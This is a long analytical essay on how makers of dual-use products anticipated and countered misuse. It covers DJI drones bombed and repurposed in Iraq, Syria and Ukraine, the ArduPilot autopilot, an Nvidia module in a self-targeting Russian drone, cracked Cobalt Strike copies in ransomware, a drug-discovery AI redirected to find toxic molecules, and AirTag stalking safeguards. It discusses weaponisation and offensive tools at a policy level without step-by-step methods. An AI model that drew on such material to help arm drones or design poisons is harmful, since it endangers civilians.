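DJI did not publicise the new zones. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reported that an outside analyst spotted them first and that the company would not say whether a government had asked for them. In VICE's *Why Is Drone Manufacturer DJI Trying to Fight ISIS?*, DJI spokesman Adam Lisberg called geofencing an advisory system and said "we never designed it to be an enforcement mechanism". DJI did not want an arms race with everyone who might misuse a drone. The restrictions also affected honest users, such as journalists in Iraq, who had to ask for an exception and could wait several days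 while DJI's staff reviewed the request. Lisberg was sure that geofencing had lost the company customers.

In May 2017 DJI announced a new activation rule (DJI, 2017). After updating the software, an owner had to log in over the internet so that the drone could load the map and flight limits for its region. Otherwise the drone would send no live video and would fly no more than 50 metres from its starting area and 30 metres high, making it nearly useless as a bomber. The rule covered only drones with the latest firmware or new versions of DJI's apps. Owners logged in with an email address and a password, which are weak evidence of identity. Apps by other companies gave DJI even less information, because outside China they activate without a user login, according to its developer guide, *Application Activation and Aircraft Binding*. DJI's *Statement on new Update Process for Activating the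 Software and Firmware* (2017) gives the rule's main purpose as helping customers follow local flight regulations, though newspapers linked it to terrorism.

The timing suggests that neither measure did much to stop the attacks. The no-fly zones were in place before the spring peak, and the fighter near Raqqa described 15 bombings a day about a month after DJI announced the activation rule. Other causes better explain the later fall in attacks. During the summer of 2017, American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who reportedly obtained, armed and distributed the drones. Troops got more jammers and better training. The group was also losing its territory. RANE had predicted in February that fighters besieged in Mosul would struggle to replace lost drones, and Brown and colleagues think the loss of territory finally made the programme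 unsustainable.

Geofencing may still have stopped some less skilled pilots, but nobody has published a count of the flights it prevented. Software locks are a weak defense against a group with a central workshop, because one technician who defeats the lock can do the same for the whole fleet. The group reportedly found a way around a separate coalition attempt to make all of Mosul a no-fly zone, though Rassler is unsure how well it worked. A perfect lock would also have stopped Iraqi forces, who by April 2017 had copied the group's method and were bombing it with their own drones.

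### Thousands of dollars against $700 million

Financial papers that the Islamic State left in Mosul show that it spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. The Pentagon launched a $700 million programme to defeat such drones. A 2017 trial in New Mexico tested whether ten systems, including four high-energy lasers, could bring down 30 target drones from more than 250 yards away. The agency responsible told The New York Times that most of the technologies were "still immature".

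Rassler says nobody can yet properly compare the two budgets, although the group clearly spent far less. The group's figure is a monthly equipment bill, while the American figure is the cost of a whole programme, which was also meant to produce defences against other opponents, including Iran, China and Hezbollah. The group's bill leaves out explosives, wages and factories the group had seized, and it may not include all the equipment. At $1,000 or more per drone, a few thousand dollars buys only a handful a month, so either each drone flew many missions or the papers record only some of the purchases.

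It is fairer to compare the cost of a drone with the cost of stopping it. Brown and colleagues report that the US Army soon reduced the cost of stopping drones to a level it could sustain by using fairly cheap commercial equipment, and that the group's drones had killed no American soldiers directly. All three worked for the Army unit whose success they describe, so their account calls for some caution, but they also concede that the Army could afford a bad ratio because it was so much richer. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research argued that countries would have to keep bombing new workshops and operators unless they addressed supply. The amount the United States spent on tracing sellers is not public.

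### What DJI foresaw

No public document shows that DJI had considered before October 2016 that its drones might be used for bombing. It had designed its geofencing for careless pilots near airports and crowds. But people could already imagine such a use, since Brown and colleagues' unit had fitted hobby drones with dummy munitions for an exercise in 2008.

DJI had an earlier chance to foresee who would use its drones. The August 2014 video showed the Islamic State flying a Phantom, DJI's best-known product, two and a half years before the company restricted flights in Iraq and Syria. DJI could not tell from the video which buyers were working for the group, but it had enough reason to ask what else the group might do with a Phantom.

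The scale of the bombing surprised almost everyone. American commanders knew that the group was interested in drones, Rassler writes, but the bombing spread before they had countermeasures widely in place. The group's drones were a tiny share of DJI's sales, and any test broad enough to catch its buyers at the point of sale would also have stopped many photographers.

Unlike Unitree, DJI could change how its drones behaved after it had sold them. It used that power only after the bombing had begun, through a system that it openly said was not built to stop determined people. According to Hunterbrook, DJI no longer blocks flights even over airports and military bases.

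## Consumer drones and open-source autopilots in Ukraine and beyond

The Islamic State kept its armed drones flying with a few workshops and a smuggling network. In Ukraine, the Russian and Ukrainian armies have used the same kinds of product on a far larger scale, backed by state budgets, factories and volunteer fundraisers. DJI is again the best-known company involved, but the weapons have also contained a free autopilot program written by hobbyists and a small Nvidia computer.

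### From camera drones to FPV drones

Ukraine had flown small drones against Russian forces since 2014, but they became ubiquitous only after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 (Greenwood, 2026, *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?*). Ukrainian pilots tracked Russian convoys with DJI drones, and Russian troops used drones to watch their own operations from above (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*). A drone hovering over a target can also guide artillery fire. Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of Russia's general staff, wrote that this made guns about as accurate as precision-guided missiles, and that Chinese commercial drones had brought "a real revolution" to artillery, according to the South China Morning Post.

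Spotting targets requires no add-on, so a rule against attaching weapons does not prevent it. Yet a shell aimed with an unaltered drone's help can kill more people than the small bomb an altered drone can carry. Both armies also adapted the Mavic, DJI's popular camera drone, to carry explosives, according to The Kyiv Independent's *China cuts drone sales to Ukraine, West but continues supplying Russia*.

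First-person-view (FPV) drones came from hobby racing. The pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera on a headset or screen, and hobbyists built many of these drones from separately sold parts. Soldiers in Ukraine now use them as small guided missiles. A Mavic that drops a bomb can return and fly again, but an FPV drone usually flies into its target and explodes, so an army needs a constant supply of cheap ones.

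The switch to FPV drones also weakened manufacturers' control over drones. DJI sells a complete drone with an app and an owner's account. But when a workshop builds a drone from motors, frames and cameras bought from different manufacturers, there may be no company that can limit where it flies or learn where someone first switched it on.

The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was using up 10,000 drones a month, according to RFE/RL's *Chinese Drones Flow To Training Centers Linked To Russian War In Ukraine*. In 2024, Ukrainian industry made 1.5 million FPV drones, or 125,000 a month. The first figure counts drones of all kinds that Ukraine used up and the second counts only FPV drones that it produced, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. A Ukrainian commander known as Madyar said that 95 percent of the drones are for the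 battlefield and the rest are for strikes on Russia, as reported in Ukrinform's *«Мадяр»: 95% дронів використовують на полі бою* (2026). His figure does not measure what share of casualties the drones cause.

### DJI between two armies

In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's vice prime minister, published an open letter to DJI's founder, Frank Wang. DroneXL (2022) printed it with the company's reply. Fedorov wrote that Russian forces were using DJI products to guide missiles that killed civilians. He asked DJI to block every product in Ukraine that had been bought and activated elsewhere, and to tell the government how many DJI products were working in the country, where they were, and where they had been bought.

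DJI replied that it did not have this information, because it could not verify users' locations and received flight data only from users who chose to send it. That is hard to reconcile with the Islamic State case, in which investigators learned where owners had apparently activated several drones. Activation records would not show where a drone was flying months later, but they might have answered part of Fedorov's request. DJI offered instead to geofence all of Ukraine if the government formally asked. The restriction would have applied to all DJI drones there, "no matter who is flying them", including those used by Ukraine's own spotters. DJI also warned that the geofence was "not foolproof", since it would not affect a drone until the drone received the new map.

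Fedorov also complained about AeroScope, a system through which DJI drones broadcast flight details to special receivers, including the position of both the drone and its pilot. According to Gordon, Fedorov said that Russian forces were using it to find Ukrainian drone operators and strike them. DJI replied that nobody could turn the broadcast off, and cited this visibility as one more reason not to use its drones on military missions. People can evidently repurpose safety features too, since a receiver that helps police find a reckless pilot near an airport can also help an army find an enemy one.

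The dispute began to cost DJI business. On 25 March MediaMarkt, Europe's largest electronics retailer, stopped selling its products. The following month DJI (2022) published a statement of its policy:

- It did not market or sell its products for military use.
- It did not provide after-sales service for products that it knew to be in military use.
- It opposed attaching weapons to its products.
- It had refused to customise products for military use or enable modifications for it.

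DJI's distributors and resellers had agreed not to sell its products to customers "who clearly plan to use them for military purposes", and DJI said it would stop working with any that could not keep this commitment. Because the commitment covers only customers who "clearly" plan military use, a reseller can keep it and still supply those who are discreet about their purpose.

On 26 April DJI temporarily suspended business in Russia and Ukraine. Its spokesman Adam Lisberg said this was a statement about the company's principles, not about any country (Magill 2022, *DJI in Russia and Ukraine*). Treating both armies alike fits a principle against all combat use, but Ukraine had wanted DJI to cut off only Russia.

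DJI later described itself as the only drone company to "clearly denounce and actively discourage" the use of its products in combat, but iFlight, another drone maker, has published the same four commitments in almost the same words. DJI had also narrowed its wording by then. Its 2022 statement ruled out sales for "military use", whereas the later one rules out sales for "combat operations", and an army can train pilots or map terrain outside combat.

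### How the drones kept arriving

More than a year after the suspension, DJI drones were still reaching Russian organisations that trained soldiers. The Ukrainian consultancy Molfar identified ten Chinese entities linked to DJI or its parent company that kept exporting to Russia until at least June 2023, and RFE/RL corroborated its findings. One recipient, a drone school called Pustelga, clearly planned military use on any reading of DJI's policy. It advertised courses for the Russian military and posted photographs of DJI drones beside explosives, and wrote in the caption that one of its graduates would soon receive them at the front.

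Molfar could not establish how many drones these buyers received. DJI told RFE/RL that it and its subsidiaries had stopped all shipments to both countries in April 2022. Molfar worked from certificates that link products to production sites, so independent dealers may have made the sales. If so, DJI would have had good reason to ask which dealers.

Ukrainians also objected that the restrictions hurt them more than Russia. In the first half of 2023, China sent a little over $200,000 worth of drones directly to Ukraine and at least $14.5 million worth to Russia. These figures overstate Ukraine's disadvantage because most of its purchases came through European intermediaries, but using intermediaries cost money and sometimes made Russian and Ukrainian buyers bid against each other. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky complained that the "Chinese Mavic is open for Russians but is closed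 for Ukrainians". He was accusing China more than DJI, and Beijing rejected such claims as baseless, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Mazurenko (2025). "Closed" was also too strong, since Ukraine's defence ministry ordered about 2,400 Mavics that same month, according to dev.ua, although it kept the suppliers' names secret.

Governments have had somewhat more effect than DJI, but only briefly. When China restricted exports of drones and components in September 2023, many Russian dealers told the newspaper Kommersant that they had sold out or doubled their prices. The trade then moved to other routes. OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia’s War Machine* found that Russians had set up companies in Kazakhstan after the invasion to import drones and electronics and send them on. UNITED24 Media, relaying Bloomberg, described a similar trade through Thailand,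 which imported less than $1 million worth of drones in 2022 and $186 million worth from China alone in 11 months of 2025. One of the main intermediaries was registered as a car rental business. Investigators from Nordsint (2026) posed as a Russian client openly seeking parts for military production and found a network of Chinese companies willing to sell.

China updated its export controls again on 18 November 2026, this time focusing on engines, autopilots and communication systems, according to Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026). Controls on parts make sense now that so many drones are assembled from separate parts. Ukraine is trying to rely less on Chinese products. Laichter's *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian company Vyriy has unveiled a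 substitute for the Mavic, which it says has about twice the range, but that the country still depends on China.

### From no-fly zones to warnings

DJI drones were still flying over the front when the company gave up its most direct control over where customers fly. In January 2024, starting in the UK and several EU countries, it began replacing its no-fly zones with "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app warns pilots but lets them decide whether to fly. DJI made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025). On 17 November, it began extending the change to "all remaining No-Fly Zones" worldwide (DJI, 2025). The company announced no exception for the zones it had created over Iraq and Syria in 2017.

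DJI argues that few countries had rules for drones when it introduced geofencing in 2013, whereas aviation authorities now publish their own maps and can identify drones from the signals they broadcast, and the law holds the pilot responsible. This argument is fair for hobbyists up to a point, but identifying pilots only makes it easier to punish them for flights that a geofence could have prevented. In the week of the change in the United States, an unauthorised DJI drone collided with a firefighting aircraft, which led The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) to question whether some pilots can follow the rules. The change probably matters little for the war in Ukraine, because DJI had never promised that geofencing would stop an army.

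### ArduPilot and the Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked air bases hundreds of miles inside Russia with drones that ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that began as a hobby project. It keeps an aircraft steady and can fly it along a route. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the attack, called Operation Spider Web, destroyed a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers. That figure is best treated as rough, because it dates from the first days after the attack, when there had been little time to check the damage.

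Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's original creators, wrote on LinkedIn, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." 404 Media describes the creators as in awe.

Anderson and the other creators could not have prevented it by then. A DJI drone depends on the company's app, maps and accounts, but open-source software doesn't depend on its authors in this way. They publish the code under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and share it, and each user can keep a complete working copy. If the project deleted its website, those copies would still work, and any user could put one back online. The authors also can't withdraw permission for a version they have already released just because they dislike how someone uses it.

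A project could release its next version under a licence that forbids use in weapons. The program would then no longer be open source by the usual definition, which does not let licences exclude a field of use, and users could keep developing the old version. A country at war would also be unlikely to obey the clause. The project can still reject new features that are useful mainly in weapons, and its volunteers can refuse to help people who are building weapons. Open Robotics is in much the same position with the robot software it gives away.

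### An Nvidia computer in a Russian drone

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws largely on reporting by The New York Times, operators sent the drone towards the station and its software then selected the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded beside people who were sheltering there.

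The wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI programs on board a machine, and no radio antenna. The computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that told it which objects to attack. That code is the stronger evidence that the drone picked its own targets. The missing antenna doesn't prove it, because much older autopilots can fly to fixed coordinates without contact with a pilot. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, so this account rests mostly on Ukrainian officials and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

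An analyst at CSIS, a Washington think tank, called these the first documented deaths from a Russian self-targeting drone. Ukraine has tested such systems too. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said it had done so in Crimea without civilian casualties, according to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026). The drone's failure to clear a building may have decided who died in Zaporizhzhia, but this was misuse as well as a malfunction, because people had sent an explosive drone to a civilian petrol station. The acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on the city's petrol stations in 24 days that month.

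Nvidia identified the module and said it does not sell the product in Russia. A spokesperson told Yildirim that Jetson Orin modules are "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups", that the company cannot track them after sale, and that it would act if it found a customer violating US export controls. The circuit board holding the module was stamped "Made in China", and resellers may have supplied it.

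An earlier warning came in June 2025, when Ukrainian military intelligence showed that another Russian drone, the V2U, used a Jetson Orin to navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Investigators have since linked the module to four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile whose module was made in March 2025, three years after the invasion.

### Attacks on civilians and the spread to other wars

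In most drone attacks on civilians, a pilot makes the final choice, but in Zaporizhzhia software made it. Greenwood, who maintains a public map of drone attacks on civilians around the world, finds that the deliberate killing of civilians with small, cheap drones has become far more common since early 2024. Examples include a Russian FPV attack on World Food Programme vehicles in October 2025, a drone strike on a Ukrainian Red Cross vehicle in June 2026, and a drone that pursued a man through a market in Kherson in August 2026. The map relies on public material, so it will miss attacks that nobody filmed or reported, and some of the increase may reflect better documentation. The footage is still incriminating, because FPV pilots watch the target until impact, which makes it harder to claim that they mistook a civilian for a soldier.

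Greenwood attributes part of the increase to both sides developing their drones openly. For four years, Russian and Ukrainian soldiers and tinkerers have posted videos, technical advice and software on Telegram and other networks, where any armed group can study them. Some experienced drone specialists have also begun working for other countries and armed groups. People evidently share their work freely even in a war, as von Hippel's windsurfers did. Makers and aid organisations can monitor what is shared, though they have to be quick. Greenwood repeats a possibly apocryphal story about a Ukrainian factory that issues a cookie with each new drone design and considers the design out of date when the cookie goes stale.

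Cheap attack drones have since spread to other wars. Reason reported in October 2026 that the militia Hezbollah had surprised the Israeli army in Lebanon with cheap attack drones guided through fibre-optic cables, and that militias on both sides of Yemen's civil war were also using cheap attack drones. For decades, drone warfare in both countries had meant rich states flying expensive aircraft.

### Which drones are "military-grade"

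The United States has tried to define which drones are dangerous. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, with some exemptions. On 21 July 2026 FCC (2026) proposed also banning the import and sale of already approved foreign models that are "military-grade". A drone or component would count as military-grade if it had any one of seven features.

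| Feature | Military use that worries the FCC | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight of 55 pounds or more | Carrying weapons, heavy sensors or supplies | Freight, large-scale farming |
| Ability to spray pesticide | Chemical or biological attack | Treating crops |
| Thermal camera | Finding people and targets in the dark | Search and rescue, firefighting |
| LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser | Mapping terrain, flying without GPS | Surveying |
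| Docking station | Round-the-clock surveillance, launching swarms | Regular inspection of a site |
| Special design to carry military equipment | Precision strikes, electronic warfare | None that is obvious |
| Swarming | Overwhelming air defences | Light shows |

Only the sixth feature is one a designer would add specifically for war. The others are useful to soldiers and civilians for the same reasons, so the definition covers a great deal of ordinary equipment. Timm (2026), in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, calls thermal imaging one of the most effective drone tools for search and rescue, and compares the list to laws that define an "assault weapon" by features that look frightening. Timm also fears that the government might disable some features on drones people already own. The FCC's proposal would not do that, since it lets people keep using drones they have bought.

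The Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, read 3,824 public comments on the FCC's rule and found that 3,770 opposed it as written and 16 supported it, according to DroneXL (2026). People who stand to lose their equipment are much more likely to comment than people who don't own a drone, and the Pilot Institute has an interest in the outcome. Its analysis also found that about 20 percent of commenters supported the broad national security goals but objected to the scope, according to Commercial UAV News. Even Skydio, an American manufacturer that would benefit from the ban, did not fully endorse it, according to TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'*.

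The case for the rule is better than it looks from those numbers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, argued that thermal and LiDAR drones have clear military value even when companies market them to rescue teams. Ukraine's purchases support this, because 1,400 of the Mavics it ordered in May 2025 were the thermal version. FDD also cited warnings from US agencies that foreign components may send the data they collect to China.

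The proposal is much better suited to preventing spying by a foreign supplier than repurposing by a customer. A thermal drone made in Ohio would remain on sale, although a criminal could misuse it as easily as one made in Shenzhen. The list is also a poor guide to what people can turn into a weapon, because it includes equipment for light shows but omits basic FPV drones with ordinary cameras and plain camera drones like the Phantom that the Islamic State used. The FCC does restrict such drones in other ways, through its ban on new foreign models and a separate proposal about certain manufacturers. At the start of December 2026, the rule was still a proposal.

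### What DJI, ArduPilot and Nvidia could foresee

By 2022 DJI knew that people could bomb each other with its drones, because it had already responded to that in Iraq. It should also have expected armies to use them, because they were cheap, good and on sale almost everywhere. DJI supplied more than 90 percent of the world's consumer drones, according to figures RFE/RL cites, so any war fought with many consumer drones was likely to involve DJI's. In its public statements from 2022, the company did not estimate how many might reach the front. Its countermeasures did not keep the drones out of the war, though the sales suspension may have raised prices and added intermediaries. The reseller agreement relied on customers to reveal their plans, and DJI failed to stop sales even to a school that posted its plans online.

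ArduPilot's creators had much less information to work with in 2007, when drones were a hobby for people who liked building things. Anderson's use of the word "crazy" suggests that they had never imagined an attack on this scale, although a single LinkedIn comment is weak evidence. By June 2025, however, Ukraine had already used ArduPilot in attacks, according to 404 Media. An open-source project can't say much about who its users are or how many it has, because anyone can get a copy without the project knowing. It therefore has to consider the four questions before each release, when it can still leave something out. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, and it might not have helped with an autopilot, because the same function steadies both bombers and mapping drones.

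Nvidia had the clearest warning, because Ukrainian intelligence publicly identified its module in a Russian attack drone about 13 months before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. From then on, if not earlier, Nvidia knew who was using the module and for what. The scale was harder to judge from a handful of wrecks, but finding the module in one weapon after another suggested a regular supply. Refusing to sell in Russia failed for the same reason as DJI's suspension. Nvidia says it cannot track modules after sale. That is probably true of the whole chain of buyers, but it might still be able to find the first one. Conflict Armament Research found the first buyers of several Islamic State drones, and Ukrainian investigators could tell when Nvidia's supply chain had produced the module in the cruise missile. Nvidia could at least ask its distributor who bought that batch.

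## Security-testing software, chemistry models and item trackers

DJI and Nvidia lost track of their products in long chains of resellers. Fortra, the American company that owns the security-testing program Cobalt Strike, sells only to vetted customers, but ransomware gangs have used pirated copies for years. Fortra openly describes the program as dangerous in the wrong hands. Apple also anticipated misuse when it launched the AirTag, a small tracker for lost keys and bags, in 2021, and included alerts to protect people from stalkers. By contrast, drug-discovery scientists wrote in 2022 that they had never thought about misuse of their AI model until a conference invitation raised it.

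### What Cobalt Strike does and who may buy it

A company that wants to test its defences can hire a "red team", security specialists who attack its network with its permission. The software Cobalt Strike helps them imitate real intruders. Its main component, Beacon, runs on computers the team has broken into and takes instructions from a server the team controls, according to Zorz (2026) in *Cobalt Strike licenses revoked by Fortra after security incident*. Beacon can copy files, record keystrokes and collect passwords. A test without these functions would reveal little about how the company would cope with a real attack, so the maker cannot remove them.

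Fortra tries to control who gets the program instead. It says it assesses every sale and trial request, including whether the organisation has a plausible use for the tool, and that the trial version does less than the full one. The licence requires ethical use and compliance with US export controls, and Fortra makes certain customers sign a further statement about permitted uses. The licensed version also marks the programs it places on a target's computer with an identifier that investigators can trace to the customer. The investigators who traced an Islamic State drone to Dubai had no such name to start from.

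These checks are stricter than anything DJI or Unitree attempted, but they don't affect someone who steals a copy. Criminals "cracked" older versions, altering them to run without a valid licence. Britain's National Crime Agency says pirated copies have circulated on illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s and have become the "go-to" tool for breaking into networks. It attributes this partly to the training guides and videos that the maker provides to customers with the legal version, which let people with little skill or money use the software.

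Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware associated with cracked copies of security-testing software to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Hospitals had to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. According to Microsoft, the intruders in the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service took over more than 80 percent of its IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Hackers acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies.

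### The campaign against illegal copies

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC (a group through which healthcare organisations share security warnings) to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control their copies of Fortra's software. The three could then alert internet providers, who helped take the servers offline, cutting the criminals off from the computers they had infected. The case included copyright claims because the criminals had copied and altered Fortra's and Microsoft's code. ArduPilot's developers have no such claim because they let anyone copy their code.

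Police followed in June 2024, when the National Crime Agency and its partners acted against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. They had prepared for more than two and a half years, and by the end of the week they had taken down 593 of the instances.

Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, from early 2025, reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 internet domains, and on average they took down a newly detected copy within a week in the United States and two weeks worldwide.

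Fortra has an interest in good results, but outside figures also show a steep decline. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the break-ins that this Google-owned security firm investigates for its clients. Beacon appeared in 28 percent of them in 2021 and 2 percent in 2025. The largest annual drop, from 28 to 15 percent, came in 2022, before the court order, so something else must have started the decline. Perhaps better detection pushed attackers towards other tools. They have many alternatives. Mandiant found part of another publicly available testing framework in 5 percent of its ransomware cases in 2025, and AI agents can now operate such tools as well.

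Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) is less encouraging. The threat-intelligence company searches the internet for servers that control hacking tools. In 2025, Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the servers the company linked to security-testing tools, down from about two-thirds in 2024. That share fell partly because the company added more tools to its count, and detections of Cobalt Strike itself declined only slightly.

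These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Recorded Future's count includes servers that belong to legitimate red teams, which nobody is trying to take down, and Fortra's 80 percent covers an earlier period. Criminals probably still use Cobalt Strike, but much less than they did in 2021. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) lists it among the ten malware families most often submitted for analysis in the first half of 2026.

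Fortra has much more control over its customers than over people who use stolen copies, as a recent incident shows. On 30 November 2026 it took its download server offline after what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event", and a week later it announced that it had revoked every current licence key. Harrison (2026), in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, told customers to move to a new version that rejects the old licences, although existing installations would keep working until their licences expired. Martin (2026) noted in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident* that Fortra did not explain what part AI had played or why it had revoked every licence. Fortra could make every paying customer change versions within weeks or months, but the revocation does not affect someone whose copy no longer checks for a licence.

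### Ordinary remote-support programs

Attackers often don't need a security-testing tool. Remote-support programs such as AnyDesk let a technician see and control a computer remotely. An intruder who installs one gets the same control, and fraudsters posing as technicians persuade people to install one. Because the program is legitimate, its presence alone doesn't mean that anything is wrong. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, commercial and other legitimate tools turned up much more often than malware. These tools included remote-control programs and WinRAR, an ordinary file-compression program that criminals use to package data before stealing it.

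Vetting each buyer, as Fortra does, would be impractical for a product that so many ordinary businesses need. A company that blocked the programs would have to send a technician to every broken computer, and a small firm that relies on outside IT support might lose that support altogether. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) recommends a less disruptive measure, in which each organisation approves a small set of tools so that any other stands out. The organisation knows which program its own technicians use, whereas to the program's maker an attacker's session looks like any other. An approved list won't stop an attacker who uses the approved program, but it leaves fewer programs that an attacker can use unnoticed.

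### The drug-discovery experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the company to give a conference talk on how such AI might be misused. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company's scientists prepared for the talk.

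Their model normally proposes molecules that might treat a disease and avoids those it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, they had it look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 candidates that met the scientists' threshold. These included known chemical weapons that were not in the training data, as well as new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

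The scientists wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck" them. They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and dangerous chemicals, but had assumed that these applied to people who worked in laboratories, not on computers. Yet they knew a great deal about toxicity, and had taught the model to predict it because a drug must not poison the patient. The same knowledge was useful for finding poisons, so nobody had to add a dangerous ability to the model.

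Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work. The toxicity scores were predictions, and some were surely wrong. The scientists did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. An attacker would also have to obtain ingredients, make the substance without being poisoned, store it and spread it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a great deal of money when it attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995. The attack killed 13 people, far fewer than it could have on a crowded subway. The agent was already well known, so the cult's difficulties had little to do with finding a formula.

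Urbina and colleagues answered that making the molecules might not be a big step, because many companies synthesise chemicals to order and governments regulate that trade poorly. This is a good argument for regulating synthesis but a weaker one that the model is dangerous, since a buyer who could get a new poison made that way might do as well with an old one. A state laboratory could make and test new candidates, but it would have its own chemists and perhaps its own models. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift. It showed how quickly experts could turn their own model towards harm, and is much better evidence about whether developers foresee misuse than about how likely an attack is.

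The scientists suggested precautions such as giving outsiders access to models through a controlled interface, setting up a hotline for reporting suspected misuse, and covering misuse in scientists' training. They acknowledged that deleting the 40,000 molecules would not erase the knowledge of how to recreate them. A restriction by one company would also have limited effect, because much of the necessary data and software is public.

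### AirTags and the people who carry them unknowingly

Apple sold the first AirTags for $29 each. The tag is slightly larger than a coin and has no satellite navigation. It sends out a short-range Bluetooth signal, and any nearby iPhone can report its location to the tag's owner without the iPhone's user noticing. Apple's network had almost a billion devices at launch, which made the tag very good at finding a lost bag or the person carrying it.

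Apple built safeguards against unwanted tracking into the AirTag from the start. An iPhone alerted its user if someone else's AirTag seemed to be travelling with them, and a tag separated from its owner for three days made a sound when moved. Older competitors offered less. Tile had sold similar trackers for years before it added a way to scan for unwanted ones in 2022.

The alerts conflict with the tag owner's privacy. If a tag always broadcast the same identifier, a shop or a stranger could recognise it and follow its owner, so the identifier changes regularly. But a victim's phone has to recognise when it is repeatedly detecting the same tag. Apple compromised by making the identifier change less often when the tag is away from its owner. Apple also had to avoid alarming everyone who borrows a relative's keys or sits on a train near someone else's luggage.

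The first design worked much better for some victims than for others. Android users received no automatic alert, although Android runs on most of the world's smartphones. The tag made a sound after three days away from its owner, which could help expose a tag planted by a stranger, but an abusive husband or boyfriend who lived with his victim would be near the tag again every evening, before the sound was due. In a 2021 test, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler had a colleague track him. His iPhone alerted him, but the tag stayed silent for three days and then chirped lightly for about 15 seconds.

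Stalkers soon used the tags. In 2022 Vice obtained 150 police reports that mentioned AirTags from eight American police departments. In 50 of them, women had called the police because they believed someone was tracking them with a tag, and 25 of these women could name a man they suspected, such as a former partner. Most of the other reports concerned ordinary matters such as theft. The figures are hard to interpret because many of the women had found out through Apple's alerts. Police records will miss victims who never learned of a tag, and might miss stalkers who used satellite trackers with no alerts. In February 2022 Apple said, without giving a number, that such misuse was rare but that "each instance is one too many".

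Apple and Google gradually filled some of the gaps.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | Apple shortened the delay before a separated tag makes a sound from three days to between 8 and 24 hours |
| December 2021 | Apple released an Android app that could find unknown tags, but only when the user started a scan |
| February 2022 | Apple announced a warning during set-up that tracking people without consent is a crime in many places, and planned louder sounds and earlier alerts |
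| May 2023 | Apple and Google published a draft standard for detecting unwanted trackers, which Samsung, Tile and other makers supported |
| July 2023 | Google began alerting Android users automatically to unknown AirTags |
| May 2024 | Apple and Google introduced alerts based on the shared standard on both kinds of phone |

Google also said in July 2023 that it would delay its tracking network until Apple had added protection to iPhones. Few makers in these cases delayed a product to protect a rival's customers. But the shared standard covers only trackers whose makers follow it.

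### How well tracker detection works

A phone's ability to detect a tag doesn't necessarily make its user safer. In *Stop Following Me!*, Turk, Hutchings and Beresford (2023) worked with a student society whose members hunt one another in a mock-assassination game, using trackers from five brands. The players knew they might be tracked and had a good reason to find the device, yet they rarely used the anti-stalking features and got little help from them. Real victims may not know to look. However, the study predates the shared alerts of 2024, which Android users receive without having to start a scan.

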